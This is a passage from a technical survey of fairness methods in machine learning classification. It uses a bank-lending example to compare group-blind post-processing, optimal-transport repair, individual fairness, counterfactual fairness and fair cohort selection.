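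On four datasets, reductions generally matched or beat the alternatives. Group thresholds left gaps statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than reductions did at a similar gap. Reweighting the training data once, rather than repeatedly, often left a substantial gap. However, Agarwal and colleagues included the group label among the features so that every method had the same information. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy reductions lose without the label.

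### The best rule without a group label

The most accurate attribute-blind rule for demographic parity follows from the charges. Let η(x) be the probability that an applicant with features x would repay, P(a|x) the probability that the applicant belongs to group a, and p_a group a's share of all applicants.

Approving this applicant is right with probability η(x) and wrong otherwise, so compared with a refusal it adds 2η(x) − 1 to expected accuracy. It also affects the gap. By Bayes' rule, the applicant counts for P(a|x) / p_a in group a's approval rate and P(b|x) / p_b in group b's. If the bank will give up λ of accuracy to reduce the gap by one unit, it should approve when

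2η(x) − 1 > λ × (P(a|x) / p_a − P(b|x) / p_b)

or, after rearranging, when

η(x) > 1/2 + (λ/2) × (P(a|x) / p_a − P(b|x) / p_b)

The bank raises λ from zero until the gap is small enough. With equal groups and λ at 0.1, which corresponds to the charge of 0.2 above, the cut-offs are:

| Probability of being in group a | Cut-off for η(x) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.44 |
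| 0% | 0.40 |

In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) interpret the rule as giving each applicant a cut-off that is the average of the two groups' thresholds, weighted by the applicant's estimated chance of belonging to each group. If the threshold is 0.60 for group a and 0.40 for the other group, someone who is 80% likely to be in group a has a cut-off of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56. If the features completely reveal an applicant's group, the cut-off is that group's threshold.

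So the rule is blind only in that it isn't given the applicant's group. It still infers the group and treats applicants differently according to the inference. This is hard to avoid, because any features that produce a gap can also be used to guess the group. In the table of twenty applicants, guessing "group a" for everyone the bank approved and "group b" for everyone it refused would be right 12 times out of 20. More generally, with two groups of equal size and a gap of 0.2, guessing this way is right 60% of the time.

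Unlike the proxy thresholds in the previous section, this rule can achieve parity between the actual groups even when the guesses are uncertain. It uses probabilities instead of treating each guess as a fact, and the bank can choose λ by measuring the gap on people whose group it knows.

### Two ways of fitting it

In *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024) start from a model trained without regard to fairness and choose which of its decisions to reverse. Each applicant's bias score is the effect of a reversal on the gap divided by the resulting loss in accuracy. If an applicant has a 52% chance of repaying and an 80% chance of being in group a, refusing the loan changes the gap by 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 units and lowers accuracy by 0.04, so the score is 30. For a second applicant who differs only in having a 58% chance of repaying, the loss in accuracy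 is 0.16 and the score is 7.5. With λ at 0.1, the bank reverses decisions that score above 10, so it refuses the first applicant and approves the second. A cut-off of 0.56 on the chance of repaying would give the same two decisions.

The method trains one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group. It then sets the threshold on a validation set with true outcomes and group labels. It tries each person's score as the threshold and keeps the most accurate one that meets the gap limit. For equalised odds, it uses a single model that predicts outcome and group together, and two bias scores per person. To score a new applicant, the bank needs only the models, the threshold and the applicant's features.

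Chen and colleagues compared the bias-score method with the group-label method of Hardt and colleagues on photographs from CelebA. The table gives percentages, and the gap is the larger of the between-group differences in true positive and false positive rates. The bias-score method had a gap limit of 1.

| Predicted trait, protected attribute | Uncorrected: accuracy | Gap | Bias scores: accuracy | Gap | Group labels: accuracy | Gap |
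|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, sex | 81.9 | 23.8 | 79.3 | 4.0 | 71.7 | 3.8 |
| Attractive, age | 82.0 | 24.7 | 76.9 | 2.0 | 71.4 | 3.4 |
| Big nose, sex | 84.1 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 1.7 | 78.2 | 0.5 |
| Big nose, age | 84.5 | 21.0 | 83.6 | 2.4 | 80.1 | 1.3 |
| Bags under eyes, sex | 85.2 | 19.0 | 83.1 | 1.7 | 80.2 | 1.7 |
| Bags under eyes, age | 85.6 | 13.7 | 83.6 | 1.8 | 81.7 | 1.6 |

The blind method is two to eight points more accurate than the group-label method, but it failed to stay within its limit on new photographs in all six tasks, and its gap was usually slightly larger. Hardt and colleagues proved that a score and a group label are enough if the scores are ideal, so a rule without labels shouldn't be this much more accurate in that case. A trained network's scores aren't ideal, and the blind method can use other information in the photograph.

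On COMPAS, the blind method did worse than the quantile mapping of Jiang and colleagues, which uses labels. Chen and colleagues suspect that 3,166 training records were too few to produce a reliable outcome model or group model. Their theory suggests that poor models mainly reduce accuracy, while any excess over the gap limit scales roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number of validation records. For the 1,056 validation records in COMPAS, this expression is about 0.08, which is far too large for a limit of 0.01 to mean much.

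Xian and Zhao's method, LinearPost, fits a rule of the same form but also handles more than two outcomes and overlapping groups. It too needs labelled data to train its outcome and group models. It then finds the thresholds by solving a linear program on unlabelled people, using the predicted probabilities in place of labels. This reduces the labelled data needed but makes fairness depend on the group model, whose predictions need only be right on average. For example, among people with the same predicted chance of repaying and a predicted 80% chance of being in group a, 80% should be in group a. Xian and Zhao prove that the gap exceeds its limit by at most the group model's error in this sense, plus sampling error.

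The sampling error is worst for small groups. The bound on it is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population and to the square root of the total sample size, so the sample must be 100 times as large to give the same bound for a group that makes up 5% of it as for one that makes up half.

Xian and Zhao compared methods that don't need a group label at prediction time, using Adult, COMPAS, census income data and biographies. Their own method, LinearPost, had the best trade-offs among post-processing methods in most cases, especially with more than two outcomes. Bias scores could reach smaller gaps but took much longer to fit. Reductions and another in-processing method were often more accurate but, in most cases, couldn't make the gap as small. The reductions runs stopped after 50 rounds, the default in AIF360. Giving LinearPost the group label generally made it more accurate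 and, in most cases, fairer.

Neither method gives a bank a score that stays fair at every cut-off. If the bank wants to approve fewer people next year, it has to refit LinearPost, whereas with rank mapping it could move the cut-off.

### Corrections without an explicit group model

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, turn training penalties into post-processing. They leave the original model alone and train a small second model whose output is added to the first one's score:

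fair score = original score + correction(x)

The correction's training objective keeps the new scores close to the original ones and penalises unfairness. Keeping the scores close requires only features. The unfairness penalty also requires group labels and, for some criteria, true outcomes, but these can come from a smaller dataset. At prediction time the system uses the original model, the correction model and the person's features. The correction model that Atwood and colleagues fitted to PaLM 2 S has the same structure.

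For linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that fitting a separate correction to a trained model gives the same solution as training with the fairness penalty from the start. In the linear case, the squared error of any model equals the error of the best model plus the squared distance between their predictions, so staying close to the best model is the same aim as predicting well. With neural networks the equivalence is only a heuristic, but in their experiments the trade-offs were similar, even with a linear correction to a three-layer network. Producing a full set of trade-offs on the Adult dataset took 12 to 15 minutes with the correction, compared with 85 to 113 for the original penalty methods. When few training records had group labels, penalties applied during training overfitted those records and did barely better than giving favourable decisions at random, while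 the separate correction still worked.

FRAPPÉ reduced violations of equalised odds by 32% to 53% on four datasets compared with FairProjection, an earlier post-processing method, while increasing prediction error by no more than 2%. Ţifrea and colleagues present this as an improvement over methods that need group labels at prediction time, but it is weak evidence about how much the labels help, because Xian and Zhao ran FairProjection without them. As with any penalty, no value of λ guarantees a particular gap.

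The paper argues that inferring people's group is ethically undesirable, and FRAPPÉ has no model that does so explicitly. But its corrections were correlated with sex, so the method still infers group implicitly.

### One map for both groups

All the methods so far need someone's group label at some point. The method in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (Zhou and Mareček, 2023) needs only the distribution of features in each group, which might come from a census. Like the methods of Feldman et al. and del Barrio et al., it repairs the data, but it applies the same map to everyone.

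The map divides each original value among several new values. If w_ij is the share of value i that goes to value j, and P_a(i) is the share of group a with value i, the groups end up with identical distributions when

Σ w_ij × (P_a(i) − P_b(i)) = 0 for every j

where the sum runs over all the original values. Among the maps that meet this condition and produce a chosen overall distribution, the method looks for one that moves values as little as possible.

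Zhou and Mareček give an example with six people. In one group, one person has a low value and two have a high value, and in the other group it is the reverse. Assigning everyone "low" or "high" with equal probability gives both groups the same distribution, but it makes the feature useless because the new value doesn't depend on the original. With only two values, no blind map can equalize the groups and keep any information. Real features have more values, so a repair may preserve some of it.

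In tests on Adult and COMPAS, a nearly complete repair brought the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together with a fairly small loss of accuracy. A barycentre-based repair that uses group labels matched the features better, but its effect on predictions was less stable, and it lost more accuracy on Adult. The tests were easier than the intended use because Zhou and Mareček computed the group distributions from the labelled test data instead of taking them from a census. They also binned most features into five levels. The method handles only one protected attribute with two values.

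The final decision step ran each person's weighted copies through a classifier and predicted positive if the copies classified as positive had at least 5% of the weight. The theorem guarantees that the copies have the same distribution in each group, but not that the same share of each group passes this 5% test.

### The objection to blind rules

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that an organisation that wants equal rates should use group labels openly. A blind rule can only equalise rates by favouring traits that are common in the disadvantaged group, whether or not they matter for the outcome, and this hurts members of the group who lack those traits.

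In one simulated example, an employer has always hired on experience alone. Women average 5 years of experience and men 11, so men get most of the jobs. The only other feature is hair length. A method by Zafar and colleagues that does not use gender at prediction time nearly equalises the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejects several women with more than 12 years' experience because their hair is short, and hires long-haired men with less experience.

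Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real applications to a US master's programme. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, the blind method turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose files resembled men's. Women as a group gained, but a method meant to help them had rejected five women whom group thresholds would still have admitted. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a rule favours applicants from subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those from male-dominated ones such as machine learning. The paper argues that the resulting incentives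 could worsen the injustice that the rule was meant to correct.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for the same approval rates in each group, no blind rule is more accurate than group thresholds based on the true probabilities. The bank example shows how large the difference can be. As before, scores run evenly from 0 to 1 in group a and from 0 to 0.8 in group b. Suppose the groups are the same size and the only feature is the score, which is an accurate probability of repayment. The bank wants to approve 30% of applicants.

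| Rule | Group a approved | Group b approved | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 0.62 | 38% | 22% | 77.4% |
| Group thresholds of 0.70 and 0.56 | 30% | 30% | 76.5% |
| Best blind rule with parity | 30% | 30% | 70.9% |

The blind rule approves scores from 0.56 to 0.80, refuses those from 0.80 to 0.94, and approves those above 0.94. Nobody in group b scores above 0.80, so an applicant who scores 0.85 must be in group a. The rule refuses them for that reason, though it would approve them if they scored 0.75. Extra features that reveal the group would bring the rule closer to group thresholds and make it more accurate, but only by making it less blind. Lipton and colleagues warn that this gives developers a reason to add features that predict the group and nothing else.

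They also compared Zafar and colleagues' blind method with group thresholds on five public datasets, requiring the thresholds to match the blind method's accuracy. The ratio below is the protected group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's.

| Dataset | Uncorrected ratio | Blind method | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
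| Credit default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Group thresholds came much closer to parity on four of the five datasets. Some of the shortfall is due to this particular method, which penalises a smooth substitute for the gap. On the credit data, the method lowered the ratio and cut accuracy from 82% to 74%, and no sensible blind rule would do both. Chen and colleagues' bias scores later gave better trade-offs than this method on Adult and COMPAS.

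Ţifrea and colleagues, by contrast, argue in FRAPPÉ that a correction based on all of a person's features can beat one based only on the group, because it can also use features that predict the outcome. Their corrections on Adult varied with marital status even among people of the same sex. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes perfect knowledge of the probabilities, and the gains they report are for equalised odds. When scores are imperfect, the extra features may well improve accuracy. But treating married and unmarried women differently to equalise rates between the sexes is close to what Lipton and colleagues object to, so the argument answers their point about accuracy but not the one about individuals.

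The more practical reply is that group thresholds are often unlawful, which leaves a choice between a blind rule and no correction. Lipton and colleagues doubt that a blind rule solves the legal problem. If a rule infers the group from other features and acts on it, they see no reason for the law to treat it more leniently than a rule that uses the label, and US employment law already covers intentional discrimination through proxies. On the merits, their case seems strong to me wherever group thresholds are allowed. Where they aren't, a blind rule can still narrow a gap, but the organisation should check which members of each group it leaves worse off.

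### What the rule still assumes about the population

A blind rule needs no population at prediction time, but its guarantee holds only for populations like the one it was trained on. Zhou and Mareček assume that their data are an unbiased sample of the population behind the group distributions. Ţifrea and colleagues leave even differences between their two training datasets to future work. The rule also learns links between features and groups, which can change from place to place. A postcode may predict membership of group b in one town but not in the next, where the rule would then lower the cut-off for the wrong people.

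At the new branch, where group b's scores stop at 0.6, the blind rule leaves the same gap as the group thresholds did, and the bank can't detect it without some local group labels. The gap is also harder to fix, because the bank can't just lower group b's threshold when the rule uses only the score. To approve 30% of each group, the rule would have to approve applicants with scores from 0.42 to 0.60 or above 0.88, and refuse those between 0.60 and 0.88, who all belong to group a.

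## Criteria that compare individuals instead of groups

Every method so far, including the blind rules, aims to equalise a statistic of some population. A bank can instead change the criterion and require that similar people get similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the standard version, individual fairness. It starts from a distance d(x, y), which measures how different any two applicants are for the task at hand. If M(x) is the probability that the bank approves applicant x, the rule must satisfy

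|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of applicants

Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores, and two people apply with a score of 0.60, one from each group. The distance between them is 0, so they must have the same chance of a loan. With group thresholds of 0.70 and 0.56, the lender refuses the first and approves the second, so these two applications are enough to show that the rule fails the criterion.

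To show that a rule passes, the bank has to consider all possible pairs of applicants, but it can sometimes do this using only the rule's formula. A rule that approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score passes in every town. A cut-off of 0.62 doesn't, because applicants with scores of 0.61 and 0.63 are only 0.02 apart but have approval chances of 0 and 1. With this distance, any rule that distinguishes between applicants has to use a lottery, as the randomised thresholds did.

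Dwork and colleagues find the rule with the lowest expected loss by solving a linear program with a constraint for each pair of people, which means 499,500 constraints for 1,000 people. If those people are only a sample, the bank still has to extend the rule to new applicants.

### Where the distance comes from

The distance determines how strict the criterion is. If every pair of applicants is at distance 1, any rule passes, and if every pair is at distance 0, everyone must have the same chance. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator would impose the distance or a civil rights organisation would propose one, and that it would be public and open to revision. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available is among the hardest parts of their framework. Fifteen years later, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that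 this difficulty still often hinders practical use.

Learning the distance from observed data is ill-posed without further context, according to *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026). For a model that diagnoses pneumonia, for example, the distance between two chest X-rays should reflect only features relevant to pneumonia. The paper presents an algorithm that provably learns a distance in one realistic setting. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) puts a similarity constraint into a language model's prompt, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

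The distance between individuals can also depend on the population. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) compares job applicants by dividing their differences in education and experience by the largest differences in the dataset. Two people whose experience differs by five years are 0.5 apart on that feature if the largest difference is ten years. If adding someone with a longer career raises the largest difference to 20 years, they are only 0.25 apart, and a rule that met the fairness criterion for them before may now fail it.

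Kearns and colleagues avoid the need for a distance between people by equalising people's error rates over many decisions, such as applications to many schools. Each rate is an average over one person's decisions, so it means something to that person. But the method learns from a sample of people and a sample of tasks, and its guarantee covers new people and tasks only if they come from the same distributions as the samples. It also offers little to someone who applies for a single loan.

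### When individual fairness implies demographic parity

Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in approval rates an individually fair rule can have between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them, provided no two people are more than 1 apart. The earthmover distance is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the two groups' distributions to match.

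In the bank's first town, the scores of people at the same rank in the two groups differ by 0.1 on average, so an individually fair rule can't produce a gap in approval rates of more than ten percentage points. Approving people with a probability equal to their score reaches that limit, with rates of 50% for group a and 40% for group b. At the new branch, where group b's scores stop at 0.6, the same rule is still individually fair, but it approves 50% of group a and 30% of group b, which doubles the gap.

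When the groups lie far apart, the criterion allows almost any gap. Dwork and colleagues describe a population that falls into two clusters, with similar people inside each cluster and very different people across them. With 1,000 people, their proportions are:

| | Protected group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Lower credit scores | 90 | 90 |
| Higher credit scores | 10 | 810 |

A lender that advertises its better loan only to the second cluster treats similar people alike, but the advertisement reaches 10% of the protected group and 90% of everyone else. A hostile lender could also show the first cluster an insulting advertisement, which would drive away most of the protected group but few other customers.

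Requiring parity as well can leave the lender with no useful rule. Suppose the whole protected group were in the first cluster. The group's chance of seeing the better offer would be that cluster's chance, while everyone else's would be an average over both clusters. The two can be equal only if both clusters have the same chance, so credit scores could no longer affect the offer.

Dwork and colleagues suggest two solutions. The first keeps individual fairness within each group but relaxes it between groups. It matches members of the protected group with people outside it, keeping the distance between matches as small as possible, and treats the protected members like their matches. The second changes the distance so that the strongest members of the two groups count as similar, on the view that unequal access to resources has left some people's potential undeveloped.

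For the bank, the second approach could mean measuring distance by rank within the group. The group thresholds would then treat equivalent people alike. But ranks require a reference sample, and the first approach needs people from both groups so that it can match them, so both ways of restoring parity again require a population.

### The same person in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with a hypothetical version of that person. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. (If the prediction is random, its distribution must be the same.)

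Changing only the recorded attribute isn't enough to show how a person would have been treated if that attribute had been different, because it may have influenced other entries in their record. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) considers whether a 27-year-old man with a 60% chance of getting a loan would have had the same chance if he had been a woman, and notes that gender also affects other features. The tests of language models on near-identical pairs ignored such effects.

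Kusner and colleagues therefore need a causal model: equations for how the attribute and some unobserved background factors produce the features. The comparison has three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from the person's features and group.
2. Change the group in the equations.
3. Recompute the features and the prediction.

Suppose the bank assumes that income, in thousands, is 40 + U in group a and 30 + U in group b, where U is a background factor with the same distribution in both groups. An applicant from group b who earns 34 has a U of 4, and would have earned 44 in group a. A rule based on income alone can fail the test because it may decide differently at 34 and 44. A rule based on U passes because the applicant's U would be 4 in either group.

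The bank needs the applicant's group label to calculate U. If two applicants both earn 44, the one from group a has a U of 4 and the one from group b has a U of 14, so the bank may approve one and refuse the other. This is the same kind of differential treatment as group thresholds, and it would probably face the same legal objection.

Leaving the group label out of a model can itself cause unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that group. A linear model that includes race corrects for the group's preference for red cars.

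The causal model also depends on a population. The bank would estimate the difference of 10 between the groups from a sample. If it used that estimate in a town where the true difference is 15, its values of U for group b would be 5 too low. If the model is right, any decision based only on U also satisfies demographic parity, because U has the same distribution in both groups. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two criteria are nearly the same.

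A larger sample can't show which causal model is right. In the bank's first town, belonging to group b might multiply a person's score by 0.8, so someone in that group with a score of 0.20 would have scored 0.25 in group a. Or the order of people might be reversed between the groups, so the same person would have scored 0.75. The second model is implausible, but both fit the two score distributions exactly. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, and that such assumptions generally can't be falsified, even by experiments on every variable. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that users must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and how to judge how close each is to the actual one. This is similar to choosing a distance in individual fairness.

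Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, entrance test scores and earlier grades.

| Predictor | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| All except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Counterfactually fair, using an inferred "knowledge" factor | 0.929 |
| Counterfactually fair, using the parts of the scores that race and sex don't explain | 0.918 |

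The fair versions have 5% to 6% more error than the full model. Kusner and colleagues suspect that the grades are biased too, so some of the added error may come from no longer reproducing that bias. To check the ordinary models for fairness, they assumed that their knowledge model was true. By that test, the full model was unfair by race. It was roughly fair by sex because the fitted equations showed only a weak link between sex and the scores, though different equations could change these results.

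### Comparing people only with those already decided

The criterion in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (Salem, Gupta and Kamble, 2021) requires each decision to be fair relative only to earlier decisions. It generalises a criterion for similar individuals that Gupta and Kamble (2018) proposed in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*. If two similar people apply for loans, the bank may lend the later applicant much more than the earlier one, but not much less.

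The bank needs a record of past decisions and a measure of the distance between applicants. It doesn't need to know who will apply next. The first decision always meets the criterion because there is no earlier applicant to compare. The criterion can also cover groups. If women and men should earn the same on average, women's average salary in 2022 must be at least as high as men's in 2020, but it may be higher.

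The one-sided criterion lets the bank learn from experience. Suppose the bank enters a new market and doesn't know whether older applicants default more often. If it had to treat similar applicants alike over time, it couldn't correct a wrong first guess. Gupta and Kamble prove that the expected loss from such mistakes then grows in proportion to the number of decisions, except in trivial cases. Under the one-sided criterion, the bank can give everyone a small loan, learn who repays, and then lend more to the safer applicants. The average loss per decision then shrinks towards zero in a broad range of settings.

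The bank may learn very little from small loans, because few people of any age default on them. It learns faster from larger loans, but making them commits it to lending at least that much to people who turn out to be risky. Salem and colleagues show that careful experimentation can keep the total loss low. For two groups and smooth, strongly convex cost functions, it grows roughly as √T over T periods, which is the best possible rate even without the fairness constraint. For more groups, the loss from their simpler algorithm grows roughly as T^(2/3).

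The criterion allows the bank to treat early applicants worse than identical people who apply later, as it does under the penalty that carries over between batches when it refuses the group b applicant in the first batch. But that penalty violates the criterion in group a, where someone with a raw score of 0.60 keeps that score in the first batch and an identical person gets 0.45 in the second.

The strict form of the criterion also prevents a bank from tightening its standards in a recession. Salem and colleagues suggest letting the permitted difference grow with the time between two decisions. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (2024) similarly gives recent decisions more weight when it measures fairness against past decisions.

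### A limited number of places

A bank can use an individually fair rule to score applicants one at a time only if it can make as many loans as the rule calls for. If it has money for only ten loans, each applicant's chance of getting one depends on the other applicants. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, call this the cohort selection problem, where exactly n people must be chosen and any two people's chances of being chosen can differ by no more than the distance between them. The chances have to add up to n, so raising one person's chance means lowering someone else's.

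*Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two places and four candidates. The method turns scores into chances of selection by raising or lowering every score by the same amount, keeping each between 0 and 1, until they add up to two. It then draws two people at random with those chances. In the second case below, only the first candidate's score has changed.

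| Candidate | Score | Chance | New score | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.9 | 0.875 |

Both selections are individually fair because the candidates' chances differ by exactly as much as their scores. The second candidate's chance still falls from 0.325 to 0.275, although nothing in that person's file has changed. Individual fairness compares people within one pool and doesn't require a person to have the same chance in a different pool.

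The problem is harder when the bank must decide on each applicant immediately. Dwork and Ilvento prove that it has no solution if the number of applicants is unknown and an adversary can choose the order in which they arrive. For example, suppose the bank has one loan and all the applicants are identical. The first applicant must have a 1/2 chance of getting the loan if two people apply and a 1/3 chance if three do, but the bank has to decide before it knows how many will apply. When the pool is known, Dwork and Ilvento shuffle the applicants and run an individually fair classifier on each in turn until the places run out. If the number of applicants left falls to the number of places left, they accept everyone who remains.

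Bairaktari and colleagues let the decision-maker keep some candidates waiting instead. With ten places and a permitted error of 0.01 in the fairness condition, their basic method may keep 1,000 people waiting, and their improved method may keep about 120 waiting.

Reserving places for a group can make individual fairness impossible. Dwork and Ilvento consider a small group and a group five times its size with the same distribution of ability. Suppose the groups have 50 and 250 people, and half of 100 places must go to the small group. Everyone in the small group gets a place, but people in the large group have an average chance of 20%. At least one person in the large group therefore has a chance at least 80 percentage points lower than an equally able person in the small group. Demographic parity would not cause this conflict, because it would give both groups a selection rate of one third.

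The rest of the cohort can also affect a person's outcome after selection. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. The company can give similar candidates equal chances of being hired and still almost always put minority candidates on a team with a more qualified majority colleague, who then gets the promotion.
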